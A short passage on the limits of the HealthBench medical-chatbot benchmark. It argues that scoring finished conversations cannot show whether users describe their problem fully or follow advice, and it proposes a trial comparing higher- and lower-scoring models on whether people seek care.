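A trial could give people access to either a higher-scoring or a lower-scoring model and record whether they sought care when they needed it. The higher-scoring model might not lead to better decisions, because people have to describe their problem before a model can help, and then decide whether to take its advice. HealthBench supplies a finished conversation, so it can't measure whether a tired parent would think to mention that the baby is eight weeks old, or would follow a chatbot's advice to go to the hospital at midnight.
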